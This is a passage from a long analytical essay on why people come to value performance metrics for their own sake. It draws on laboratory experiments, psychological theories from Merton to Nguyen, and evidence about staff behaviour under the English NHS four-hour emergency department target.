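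Akinyele interprets this as surrogation and attributes it to inattentional blindness, people's tendency to miss things in plain view when they are concentrating on something else. Greed is a simpler explanation. The bonus rewarded the choice that he counted as surrogation, so a participant who understood what the cheaper chemicals would do to the water could still have chosen them for the money. The effect on water quality was also part of the decision, so it would be odd for participants to overlook it.

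Akinyele acknowledges that managers may surrogate consciously because they care only about their metrics. By the definitions used here, a manager who does that for a bonus is gaming the metric rather than surrogating. The chess experiment avoids this problem by removing the reward in its last phase. Akinyele's results would have been far more informative if participants had made a second decision after everyone had moved to fixed pay.

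The experiment would also have been more informative if the task had a right answer. In chess, the engine score gives a good estimate of what each board is worth, so a researcher can tell when a bet is too large. Here, nobody can say which of the nine chemical treatments a sensible manager should have picked, especially as cutting costs was part of the job. Participants on fixed pay chose near the middle of the scale on average, which could reflect a little surrogation or none.

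Culture had no detectable effect. Choices under the rigid council were about half a point higher, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.345). Culture didn't change the effect of pay either. The participants had evidently understood the descriptions, because they gave very different answers when Akinyele asked them what the council was like. He suggests that they may have noticed the culture without absorbing it, or that the money mattered more to them.

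The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Akinyele's figures are consistent with the rigid council changing the average choice by anywhere from about −0.6 to +1.6 points, and the upper end is two thirds of the effect of pay. Reading a paragraph about an imaginary council is a weak substitute for spending years under a real one. If the rigid council had made a difference, obedience would have been a good explanation, since participants knew that this council wanted the largest saving regardless of the warnings.

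### Would the results hold up again?

Direct replications of these experiments are hard to find. Akinyele's comparison of fixed pay with a bonus resembles the work of Choi and colleagues, but he used a different task and left out the later stage without incentives, so his result does little to confirm theirs. Several of the other studies come from overlapping teams. William Tayler, for example, co-wrote both papers by Choi and colleagues, the study of measures without pay, and the brain-imaging study.

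Effects reported in the social sciences are often smaller when other researchers repeat the studies. In a large replication project, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that between 42.5% and 63.1% of results replicated, depending on the discipline. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, therefore fell from about 6% to 1%.

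Small studies are unlikely to detect effects of that size. If the true correlation is 0.10, an experiment with 80 participants has only about a one in seven chance of producing a statistically significant result, and it would need nearly 800 participants to have a four in five chance. When a small study does detect a weak effect, its estimate is usually too large, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance.

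The effect of pay on Akinyele's participants corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find it again in some form. But few people would doubt that a bonus for choosing cheaper chemicals leads people to choose them. Two subtler findings are more interesting: chess players keep their bias after the boss has gone, and people favour a measure nobody pays them for. These findings most need repeating, with more people and by researchers who had no part in the original experiments.

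### Mistaken belief or changed desire?

Most of these researchers set out to study belief, and they interpret their results as evidence that people misunderstand what a measure means. But they mainly observed choices, which can reflect desires as well as beliefs. A chess player who bets too much on material in the last phase may overestimate how many games material decides. He could also enjoy being on the side with more pieces and be willing to lose a little money for it.

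Belief is the more likely explanation in this case. The boss judged the players for only ten boards, which gave them very little time to grow fond of a number, and their careers, reputations and relationships with colleagues didn't depend on it. The people Nguyen describes as captured by a metric have often lived with it for years. An experiment that lasts an afternoon and pays a few dollars can hardly reproduce that, so people may come to love a metric at work even if no one does in a laboratory.

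Researchers could separate the two by correcting the belief before the last phase. They might show each player the engine scores of the boards he had just bet on and the results of those games, until he could say correctly that a positional lead of 4 wins as often as a material lead of 4. If he still bet more on material, the remaining explanations would be habit and desire. Giving him the same information in a new form, such as a written description of each position, would disrupt the habit of looking at the material count first. A player who then asked for the count and still bet by it would be much more like the hotel manager who checks her survey score on holiday even though she knows the survey is worthless.

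## How does a means become an end in a person's mind?

The chess players bet on a boss's behalf for only ten boards, but an emergency nurse may work under the same four-hour target for fifteen years. Sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed several ways she could come to care about the figure. Some would leave her with a mistaken belief and others with a new desire, and they lead to different predictions about what she will do once her reward ends.

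### Obedience that outlives its reasons

Merton began with a large organisation's need for many people to act predictably. Managers can't wait for each official to work out why a rule is worth following, so they encourage devotion to duty, methodical habits and a keen sense of the limits of one's authority. Merton thought these feelings usually end up stronger than the job requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Officials then become devoted to the rules instead of the aims behind them, and they apply a rule even to cases that nobody foresaw when it was written.

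Career incentives strengthen an official's attachment to rules. An official who can look forward to promotion by seniority, a rising salary and a pension adapts his thinking to that prospect and becomes timid about exceptions. He is hard to classify, because following a bad rule to protect a pension is close to gaming. Merton accepted that self-interest explains part of officials' resistance to change, but he thought pride of craft probably mattered more. He noted that even pickpockets take pride in their craft and enjoy emptying a left front trouser pocket despite the extra risk.

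He relied on illustrations such as Balchen's citizenship case and did not compare officials before and after they joined an organisation. His account fits a nurse whose training taught her to follow protocols without argument, but not the couple who gave up the opera for their step counts, because their walking did not come from an employer's discipline.

### Easy questions and uncomfortable facts

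Attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face, needs no discipline. Nguyen caught himself doing this as a parent, according to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his 2026 book of that name. He thought he should reduce his son's screen time, whether the boy was watching rubbish or building elaborate architecture in Minecraft. It is easier to count minutes than to judge the worth of what a nine-year-old is doing. Nguyen noticed how poor the measure was when his own screen time shot up in a week he had spent reading two translations of Kant on his iPad.

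In his paper on value capture, Nguyen suggests that numbers come to mind so easily because they are familiar to everyone. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to accept a claim if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font, apparently because they take ease of understanding as a sign of truth. People may make the same mistake with scores. This is an inference from experiments that weren't about scores, though it fits the finding that people who took longer over their answers surrogated less.

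Attribute substitution means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. It can't explain why a hotel manager who knows her survey score is worthless still wants it to rise, because she answers the hard question correctly whenever anyone asks.

Dissonance reduction starts with something a person has done. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and that they often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. A nurse who has sent the man with chest pain to the ward early to protect her bonus still thinks of herself as a good nurse, and she can't undo the move. Her belief that the ward was a worse place for him is the easiest thing to change.

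In the best-known experiment, from 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks and then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who received $20. Those with $20 had an obvious excuse for lying, so they had less need to change their minds. If this carries over to hospitals, a small bonus that is just enough to make nurses distort their work would lead more of them to sincerely believe in the metric than a large bonus would.

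The evidence for that detail has weakened. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a related experiment, run in 39 laboratories, in which students wrote essays against their own views. The theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse would change their attitudes more than students who did not, but they changed no more. Bentley's analysis of the chess players' lasting bias still gives the theory some support.

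Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, observed that people often become what they at first pretend to be, like a professional hostess who grows fond of a role she once found tiresome. Cognitive dissonance can explain such a change only if the person felt a conflict to begin with. A nurse who trained under the four-hour target, and never thought it was wrong to move a patient early to meet it, has no such conflict to resolve.

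### Wanting what used to be merely useful

The oldest of these explanations of changed desire is about money. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill observed that money in itself is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it buys. But because money comes before so many satisfactions, they begin to associate it with them, and some end up wanting it for itself. Mill noticed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while a person's other desires fade.

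Mill was defending the view that people ultimately want only happiness, so he concluded that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore objected that Mill was contradicting himself. Mill had argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, and now he admitted that they desire money too. The objection damages Mill's ethics much more than his psychology, since misers exist whichever theory of happiness is right.

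Association explains how a nurse might come to love a performance figure that has brought her praise every month for years. But by the same reasoning, a commuter should come to love the train that has taken her to a paid job every workday for thirty years, and she probably doesn't want to ride it on her days off.

Allport went further and argued that an adult's motives can become fully independent of the ones they grew from. He called this functional autonomy. In one of his examples, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker. The link between the two motives is purely historical. Allport's other examples include a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work loses him money, and rats that kept performing a trick they had learned for food after they had eaten their fill. He also cites an industrial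 finding directly relevant to metrics, that workers who sped up for a special incentive kept to the faster pace after it ended. He gives no details of that research, and he describes the faster pace as a habit.

The psychologist William McDougall had objected to the idea that practice turns a means into an end. If it did, he argued, people should be most driven to use their most practised skills, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A child learning to walk does so for its own sake only until walking becomes automatic. A scholar never finishes learning and so keeps wanting to learn.

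His reply implies that a help-desk technician who always meets a quota of twenty tickets a shift will probably lose interest in the number, while an academic could stay interested in her citation count for life because it has no upper limit.

In Scotland, the share of patients with a recorded care plan fell steeply once payments to doctors stopped, although many doctors had been recording plans for years. This is a problem for Allport's theory. He could answer that ticking a box is too easy to become a motive. But if he treats persistence as evidence of autonomy and explains stopping by saying the skill was already mastered, the theory fits either result, unless someone decides beforehand which skills people have yet to master.

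### When work and its goal feel like one thing

In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose a more testable theory, that people do something for its own sake when the activity and its goal have fused in their minds. Someone strolling in a park, for example, would find it odd to be asked what the stroll is for. Fishbach and Woolley review the evidence in *The structure of intrinsic motivation* and describe the fusion as stronger when the activity and the goal often occur together, when the goal follows quickly, and when the activity serves only that goal.

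On this theory, even money can become intrinsic to an activity. Gamblers want to win money, but the excitement of winning is part of pulling the lever. Fishbach and Woolley describe an experiment by Melnikoff and colleagues in which people clicked on tiles to earn a bonus. The more closely clicking was tied to getting the bonus, the more absorbing people found the game. A technician who hears a chime and sees his total rise each time he closes a ticket is in much the same position. He may come to enjoy closing tickets whether or not the computers work afterwards.

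Adding a second goal can weaken the fusion of a means with its end. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised a "Good Player Award" to young children who liked drawing. Once the award was no longer available, the children drew much less than before. Fishbach and Woolley argue that the award had weakened the link between drawing and self-expression. They think rewards rarely have this effect in paid jobs, where people expect them, and that a bonus may even make work more enjoyable.

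The theory is weakest at explaining people who want the number but don't enjoy the activity and would gladly skip it. Researchers usually measure the motivation it describes by asking whether an activity is interesting or fun. Nguyen describes people who pursue step counts even though it hurts their knees, and academics who do work that bores them to get into highly ranked journals.

### From pressure to accepted value

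Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory has more room for such joyless effort. Ryan and Deci (2019), in *Brick by Brick*, describe how it grew from a narrow theory of intrinsic motivation into a general one, which includes an account of how people internalise demands that began outside them. The theory distinguishes four degrees of internalisation:

- **External regulation:** a nurse hurries patients out because she will be paid or blamed.
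- **Introjection:** she does it because she would feel ashamed of a late departure and proud of a good month, even if nobody else knew.
- **Identification:** she has considered the target and agrees that it matters.
- **Integration:** she has also reconciled it with her other values, such as honesty and kindness to frightened patients.

People don't have to pass through these in order, and someone can stay at introjection for her whole career. The experiments on ego-involved persistence described earlier are good evidence that introjection is real, since people whose self-esteem was at stake often kept working at a task without enjoying it. Introjection may be the most common way for an employee to care about a number. It falls between gaming and sincere adoption, because the nurse is seeking a reward but gives it to herself.

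Ryan and Deci's theory does less to explain why she internalises the metric instead of its purpose. She could feel ashamed of neglecting a patient just as easily as of a late departure, and her hospital presumably told her to care about both.

### Nguyen's argument

Nguyen's answer is that numbers have advantages over richer values when people think and when they talk. His full argument also covers why this harms them, and it runs roughly as follows:

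1. Large institutions need measures that strangers can apply and add up, so their metrics leave out whatever takes local knowledge to judge.
2. The resulting clarity gives metrics an advantage in private reasoning and in public justification.
3. People therefore often take over a metric exactly as it stands and let it dominate their decisions.
4. People live better when they can adjust their values in the light of experience.
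5. An individual can't adjust an institution's metric, and a private version would lose the clarity that made it attractive.
6. So people who take over metrics lose the ability to fit their values to their own lives, and tend to live worse.

Nguyen relies on the historian Theodore Porter for the first premise. Land in England was once measured in hides, a hide being enough land to support a family. This measured what people most wanted to know, but a hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only locals knew how large it was. Distant officials couldn't use it, so governments came to prefer the acre.

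Metrics appeal to people privately, partly because they are easy to understand, as already described, and partly because they relieve people of uncertainty about their values. Ordinary values conflict, and people rarely know whether they have lived up to them. In a game, players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it, and Nguyen thinks that adopting a metric brings the same pleasure into working life. Metrics are also useful in public because a number needs no explanation. Nguyen describes a slightly fictionalised campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The academics cared about creativity, but they settled on demanding 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour, because administrators could understand those demands and successive representatives could track them.

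The fourth premise comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how their lives go while they pursue them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then sought out elegant climbs, did them as delicately as he could, and began to come home feeling restored. A Fitbit's owner can't similarly change how the device counts steps.

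Nguyen's argument does not apply to someone who uses a metric as a proxy under her own control, because she still checks it against what she really wants. Without this exclusion, the argument would apply to anyone who looked at a clock. But the exclusion makes the third premise harder to support, because a researcher must find out whether people ever check the metric against what they want, as well as whether they use it.

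His most useful evidence, which he takes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, concerns the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The index came with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, though no money or other concrete reward depended on it. But their reputations did depend on it, and a minister who understood the index's faults might still have wanted to avoid a bad headline.

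*The Score* explains why people can love scores in games and suffer from them at work. As 99% Invisible summarises it, a player takes on a game's goal temporarily, often for the sake of an interesting struggle, and can drop it whenever she likes. An employee who drops her performance targets loses her job. Nguyen advises her to keep an ironic distance where she can, by remembering what she needs the number for and being willing to trade it away. Capture may need little pressure, as his own experience shows. When he was a young philosopher, nobody told him to care about journal rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms, and he soon assumed that success meant climbing the list.

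### Two objections

Michael Ridge (2021) argues in *The Value of Value Capture* that an oversimplified value can make a person's life better. Replying to an earlier version of Nguyen's argument, he says values can be "wrong" because they are inaccurate or because living by them makes one's life go worse. He thinks Nguyen moves from one meaning to the other too quickly.

His main example is someone at high risk of alcoholism. Ideally, she would have an occasional glass of wine, and any single glass carries very little risk. But she could justify every glass this way, and together they could ruin her. She is better off believing she must never drink, even though that is too simple to be true, and an app that counts her sober days may help her believe it.

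Emergency departments can have the same structure. Each patient who stays past four hours may have a good reason to, but fifty such patients fill the corridors and delay the next ambulance. A nurse who treats the four-hour limit as sacred will sometimes be wrong about a patient, but could still do less harm than a colleague who judges every case on its merits. This depends on how often exceptions are worth making, and chest pain is a strong candidate for one. Ridge finds such devices much more promising outside the workplace, where people choose them freely. Nguyen also accepts in the 2024 paper that value capture is a trade-off and isn't always wrong, so the two disagree less than Ridge's title suggests.

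Jared Henderson, in *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, questions the contrast with games. He once made a joke during a game about somebody's recently dead mother, which broke the players' immersion. He says he would not have made it outside the game, and he would like a fuller explanation of where a game's boundaries lie. If players can't always keep a game's values inside the game, being free to quit may protect them less than Nguyen supposes.

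Neither objection applies to the claim that clear numbers attract people. A bigger problem for that claim is that everyone in a department sees the same number, and some of them still despise it.

### What each explanation predicts when the reward ends

Most of the explanations predict that the nurse will carry on if the hospital cancels her bonus but keeps recording departure times, so her persistence alone can't show which explanation is right. They differ more over what would make her stop.

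| Explanation | After the bonus ends | What should stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Merton's loyalty to rules | Continues | Moving to a workplace that doesn't honour the rule |
| Attribute substitution | Continues, perhaps less strongly | Hiding the figure, or making her think about each patient |
| Dissonance reduction | Continues, especially if the bonus was small | Admitting to herself that she did it for the money |
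| Mill's association | Continues, then probably fades | A long period in which the figure brings her nothing |
| Allport's functional autonomy | Continues indefinitely | Complete mastery, with nothing left to improve |
| Fusion of means and ends | Continues if she enjoys the work itself; drops if the bonus was the exciting part | Separating the work from the goal she had fused with it |
| Introjection | Continues | Feeling secure about her worth as a nurse |
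| Nguyen's value capture | Continues | Colleagues ceasing to talk in terms of the figure, or her own reflection |

Fishbach and Woolley report research by Goswami and Urminsky in which incentives reduced people's motivation, but only briefly. A manager who checked on his staff a week after cancelling a bonus might therefore see a dip in motivation and wrongly conclude that they had only ever wanted the money.

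Psychologists disagree about whether habit is a real alternative to these explanations. Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska have argued that every human action serves some goal, habits included. If so, a nurse who still starts the discharge paperwork at three hours must still want something from it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reject this view, and discuss a professor who kept heading for his building's old entrance when he meant to use a new one. When a barrier stopped him, he thought about what he was doing and went in another way. If he had wanted the old entrance, he would have looked for a way round the barrier. Mill made the same distinction in 1863, when he wrote that people may do from habit what they no longer want for itself.

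## Did staff in English hospitals adopt the waiting-time target as an end?

There is little evidence that many staff in English emergency departments came to value the four-hour target for its own sake. They have worked under it for about twenty years, which should be long enough for any of these processes to happen. Most staff who have spoken to researchers say they hurry patients out because they are under pressure, and many dislike doing it. A few accounts suggest a milder effect, in which nurses on a busy shift can forget the target's purpose.

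### What hospitals had to achieve

The government announced the target in 2000, when newspapers often reported on patients lying on trolleys for hours. The time is measured from a patient's arrival until the hospital admits her to a ward, sends her home or transfers her elsewhere, so it includes treatment as well as waiting. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, hospitals at first had to meet the limit for 90% of patients, and by 2005 for 98%. A new government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010.

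*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), an economic study of the policy, reports that managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week also paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, compared with the $140 it earned for treating an average patient. From 2001, the Department of Health published star ratings to shame poor performers. These penalties fell on hospitals and their managers, and nurses felt them mainly as pressure from their superiors.

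Hospitals no longer come close to the 95% standard. In December 2019 they met the four-hour limit for 79.8% of patients, then the lowest share on record, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies article *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020). *Zero to Hero* (Kirk, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives a low of 57% for 2022, apparently for major departments alone. The 95% standard still exists, but NHS England's working goal for March 2026 was 78%.

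### One department's claim of internalisation

*National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* (Vezyridis and Timmons, 2014) comes closest to reporting sincere adoption. In 2008, Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed 28 staff in the emergency department of one of Britain's largest hospitals, which saw 146,000 patients a year. Nineteen were nurses, four were nurse practitioners who treated minor injuries themselves, and five were assistants, managers or administrators. The researchers also tried to recruit doctors, without success.

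The department's main computer screen listed every patient, with a column that turned green, amber or red according to how close the patient was to a "breach". This was the staff's word for a stay of more than four hours. Staff met every week to discuss why breaches had happened. The nurses who coordinated each shift passed the pressure on to specialist doctors from other departments. They could "ring and harass" a doctor until he came, and if he didn't, they would record his absence as the reason for the breach.

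Vezyridis and Timmons conclude that staff gradually "started internalising the values and outcomes of accountability", which they associate with producing more accurate information. Caring about accurate information is different from wanting short stays, because a nurse who cares about accuracy will record a stay of four hours and ten minutes correctly even though it misses the four-hour target.

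The staff quoted mostly valued the target for its practical benefits. One said it gave the department "a bit of ammunition" against colleagues elsewhere in the hospital who had thought emergency waits were none of their business. Almost all said they would not want to go back to when patients could wait two days for a ward bed. A charge nurse who first saw the tracking system as "big brother" later found it useful for seeing where problems lay. In Ryan and Deci's terms, this is identification, because these nurses had considered the target and agreed with it for a reason. They could presumably stop agreeing if it stopped helping patients.

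Other comments were less favourable. A nurse practitioner compared the work to a conveyor belt, and some staff said the pressure to speed up made it hard not to sacrifice patient care. Vezyridis and Timmons describe a "stark conflict" between clinicians' traditional values and the new managerial ones, and nurses who feel such a conflict have not forgotten what the target was meant to achieve.

The study also included only people who had worked in the department for at least a year before the changes and were still there in 2008. Those who hated the target most may have left by then. Kirk and colleagues interviewed one former emergency nurse who said the job required her to walk past patients asking for help, and she cared too much to do it. If many nurses leave for that reason, the remaining staff can be more attached to the target on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

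### Staff who meet the target and resent it

Hoyle and Grant (2015) interviewed 31 nurses in British hospitals for *Treatment targets in emergency departments*, 11 from emergency departments or admissions units and 20 from surgical or medical wards. Most did not think the waiting-time target was clinically helpful. The emergency nurses described heavy pressure from senior staff and said this pressure harmed the care of most patients. They said they still treated the sickest patients properly, even if that meant breaching the target.

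The exception shows that the target had only limited weight with staff, but not how much of that weight came from fear and how much from attachment to the figure. The nurses' view that the target harmed most patients is more informative, because someone who mistook short stays for good care would not say that. Surrogation is therefore unlikely here, and since the nurses also complained of pressure from their seniors, fear explains their behaviour better than attachment to the figure does.

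About half of the ward nurses had changed how they worked to help emergency colleagues meet the waiting-time target. Loyalty or pressure seems a likelier reason than attachment to the target, because it measured another department's performance.

Doctors describe much the same pressure. *Austerity measures and the transforming role of A&E professionals* (Kerasidou and Kingori, 2019) draws on interviews with nine doctors and seven nurses in three English A&E departments in 2017. One doctor had a patient who needed a neck scan that would be very difficult to arrange that night. The risk was low, so the doctor decided to send the patient home in a collar until the next day, but felt uncomfortable about letting patient flow outweigh clinical care. Another doctor called the target "just a measure of time", and a nurse spoke of having to "nurse the target" instead of the patient. The invitation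 to take part mentioned austerity, which may have attracted people with complaints, but the staff quoted here clearly knew the difference between the metric and its purpose.

Nine experienced nurses in one British department judged the target a success overall, despite worries about workload and quality of care. Gruber and colleagues quote one who remembered going home at eight in the evening and finding some of the same patients there the next morning. Australia introduced a similar rule from 2009. In later interviews with 119 emergency staff from 16 departments there, 109 described more stress and lower morale, and 14 had suffered or seen bullying over compliance. But 28 said the extra staff and resources that came with the rule had improved morale.

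Interviews can't establish what people want, because a nurse who has come to care about a target for its own sake may be ashamed to admit it. Kirk and colleagues partly avoided this problem by watching nurses at work for 200 hours in two English departments, as well as carrying out 35 interviews. In one children's area, a boy had been there for nearly four hours and was still waiting for a specialist to look at his X-rays. The nurse rang one senior colleague after another and tried to arrange a bed in case the boy needed it. Her voice stayed calm, but she sighed and looked increasingly tense. The specialist arrived with a few minutes left, the hospital admitted the boy, and the relief was obvious. The nurse said afterwards that most ward staff don't "get it" when a patient is about to breach the target.

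She could have acted this way because she sincerely wanted every patient to leave within four hours or because she expected trouble after a breach. Kirk and colleagues favour the second explanation, writing that staff hoped to avoid "undesirable repercussions". Better evidence would have been whether she kept ringing for the boy after his four hours had passed.

### The nurse who answered with a time

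The account that most resembles surrogation is by a nurse, Karen Sanders. In *Staff stories*, a series on the website of the health charity the King's Fund, she describes being in charge of a busy emergency department. She writes that, not long ago, a nurse asked by a doctor for a patient's vital signs would have given the blood pressure, oxygen level and pulse. Now the nurse replies, "3 hours 40 doctor and it's not looking good on the bed situation!"

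On the shift she describes, managers keep ringing about patients near the limit, so she harasses the doctors. One manager demands to know why a sick child is still in the department when a ward has a bed ready. A senior doctor grabs the phone from her and says he will decide when the child is safe to move. Then he tells her that his patients matter more than her "ridiculous computer screen". She realises she should have said this herself and is ashamed.

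Answering a question about a patient's condition with the time is almost a literal case of attribute substitution, though Sanders may have exaggerated for effect. She was also afraid, because she expected to be blamed for any breach. But she recovered when the doctor simply reminded her of the patients, without giving her any new evidence about the target. This suggests that her attention had narrowed while her values stayed the same. If she had come to want the figure for itself, she would more likely have been annoyed with him for causing a breach.

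Nguyen's application capture also fits Sanders's case, because for a time she seems to have used the clock to judge how well she was nursing. Her account is good evidence that this can happen to a conscientious nurse, but it can't show how often it does, and she wrote it afterwards to make a point about integrity.

### What the rush before four hours reveals

In 2011–13, more than 10% of patients at major English departments left in the last ten minutes before the limit. Gruber and colleagues used records of 24.7 million visits from those two years to estimate when patients would have left if there had been no target. They had no good data from before the target, and it applied to every hospital, so they could not simply compare departments with and without it. Instead they used a method called bunching, which economists developed to study how people respond to tax thresholds. It has four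 steps:

1. Count how many patients leave in each ten-minute interval after arrival.
2. Set aside the stretch where the target could plausibly matter, which here runs from 180 to 400 minutes.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside that stretch, and continue it across the gap. The curve estimates how many patients would have left in each interval without the target.
4. Compare the curve with the real counts. Every extra patient who left before 240 minutes should be missing from the counts after 240 minutes, and the researchers chose 400 as the upper end so that the two would balance.

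By this method, the target shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 19 minutes, or 21 minutes in the published version (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023).

The bunching of stays just under four hours is evidence about staff motives. A nurse who only wanted short stays would value cutting a stay from 4 hours 5 minutes to 3 hours 55 no more than cutting one from 2 hours 5 minutes to 1 hour 55, so she would have no reason to make a special effort at the end of the fourth hour.

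Gruber and colleagues also looked at how the patients already in a department affected the waits of new arrivals. For new arrivals likely to need more than three hours, the effect of the existing patients changed abruptly at the four-hour mark. Gruber and colleagues conclude that doctors took time away from these new arrivals to deal with patients who were about to breach. This resembles the test of how staff treat patients who have already stayed too long, and it counts against the idea that staff had come to value speed for its own sake. It doesn't count against a sincere attachment to the target itself, because a nurse who hates to see anyone wait past four hours has also failed once a patient does.

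In April 2011, the month these records begin, the government gave the target less prominence by making it one of several measures of quality. Hospitals were still paying fines, so the bunching that followed does not show that the behaviour outlasted the incentive.

False entries could also produce bunching. Gruber and colleagues doubt that they explain much of it, because 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. Hospitals that freely invented departure times would presumably have invented enough to meet the target. Admissions to wards also jumped just before four hours, which false departure times alone would not explain.

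### More admissions and fewer deaths

The jump in admissions may not mean that doctors changed how they treated patients. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so if staff bring their departures forward, the admission rate before four hours will rise even with no change in treatment. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. They call a real change in how doctors treat the same patients the distortion effect.

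Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 patients leave during the fourth hour. Sixty would have left then anyway, and staff have moved the other 40 forward. Without a target, doctors would have admitted 30% of the first group and 50% of the second. The composition effect alone would then give an admission rate of

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%,

and anything above 38% is distortion. The real figures were similar. Gruber and colleagues expected a rate of 37.9% from composition alone, and the actual rate was 4.6 percentage points higher.

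Doctors therefore seem to have admitted some patients only because the waiting-time limit was near. The extra admissions brought no detectable increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital, and Gruber and colleagues think many were "placeholders" made to meet the target. This operational distortion occurred on a national scale and raised the cost of treating affected patients by about 5%.

Yet among patients affected by the target, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and deaths within a year fell by about 3%. This meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, according to an estimate in the IFS article. Mortality fell most for the conditions where the target had cut waiting most, while extra admissions made no apparent difference. The gains were largest for patients with sepsis, strokes and other conditions in which delay is dangerous.

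If these results are right, hurrying patients through was good for them on average, so a nurse who believed that short stays were good care was less mistaken than she might seem. A nurse who cared only about her patients might well have hurried too. A nurse's motive would show only when the target conflicted with a patient's interests, as with a needless admission or an early move for the man with chest pain.

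Gruber and colleagues' estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff moved forward were otherwise like those who still stayed past four hours. The interviews put this assumption in some doubt. Gruber and colleagues checked it by comparing traits that staff could use to select patients but couldn't change, such as age, as VoxEU explains in an account of the study. The two groups were alike in age and in the share who came by ambulance, and differed only slightly in the share of men.

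But Hoyle and Grant's emergency nurses said that they let the sickest patients stay past four hours. If that was common, the patients who stayed longer were sicker than those whom staff moved forward. The method would then overestimate how many of the moved patients would have died without the target, and so how many lives the target saved. The checks could easily miss this, because age, sex and arrival by ambulance together explain only about 6% of the variation in deaths. A 14% fall in mortality is also a lot to expect from saving twenty minutes. The target may well have saved lives, but probably fewer than the headline figure suggests.

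### Gaming by hospitals

Bevan and Hood collected many examples of gaming from the target's early years, and much of it looks like the work of managers. Surveys by the British Medical Association reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Anyone who wanted short stays for their own sake would also want them when nobody was recording them, so this evidence is about as clear as real events could provide that the people responsible did not see short stays as an end.

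Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Those patients waited as long as before, and perhaps longer, but their recorded stays were short. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each patient they had decided to admit, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Managers who did these things wanted a good record. They may have wanted it for its own sake, but the risk of losing their jobs over a bad one is enough to explain what they did.

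Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. People may misjudge how long they waited, particularly when they are in pain, but the gap of 19 percentage points is large enough that false entries could also account for much of it.

Bevan and Hood divide the people who provide public services into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" do their best and neither volunteer bad news nor manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but game its targets when they have a reason and a chance. "Rational maniacs" reject those goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example of this last type is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients.

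A nurse who has sincerely adopted the target doesn't fit any of these types. Bevan and Hood would probably count her as a reactive gamer, though, because their definition of gaming includes "hitting the target and missing the point", which she does in good faith. They conclude that a significant minority of organisations were gaming, from 7% to 33% in the studies they cite, most of which concerned targets for ambulances and waiting lists. Some of the behaviour behind those figures could have been sincere. The figures also count whole organisations, which may include both cynical managers and nurses who believe in the target.

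In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) examined data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. Waiting times improved dramatically, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence that staff had neglected unmeasured work. They also found no evidence of gaming, which they define as making performance look better than it is.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood gathered reports of what particular hospitals had done, while Kelman and Friedman looked for effects in national data, where a trick used by a few hospitals might not show up. Kelman and Friedman also define gaming narrowly, as making performance look better than it is. A nurse who moves a patient to the ward too early has not done that, because the patient really has left the department on time. An absence of harm is weak evidence about motive,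 because nurses who cared only about patients could have produced the same national figures as nurses who had adopted the target as an end, if meeting it usually served patients well.

### Mid Staffordshire

Critics of targets often point to Stafford Hospital, where patients suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009. The barrister Robert Francis led a public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital. He concluded in 2013 that the trust had pursued national waiting targets, a balanced budget and the greater independence of "foundation" status at the expense of acceptable care. He also described a culture in which staff put up with poor standards and were afraid to speak out.

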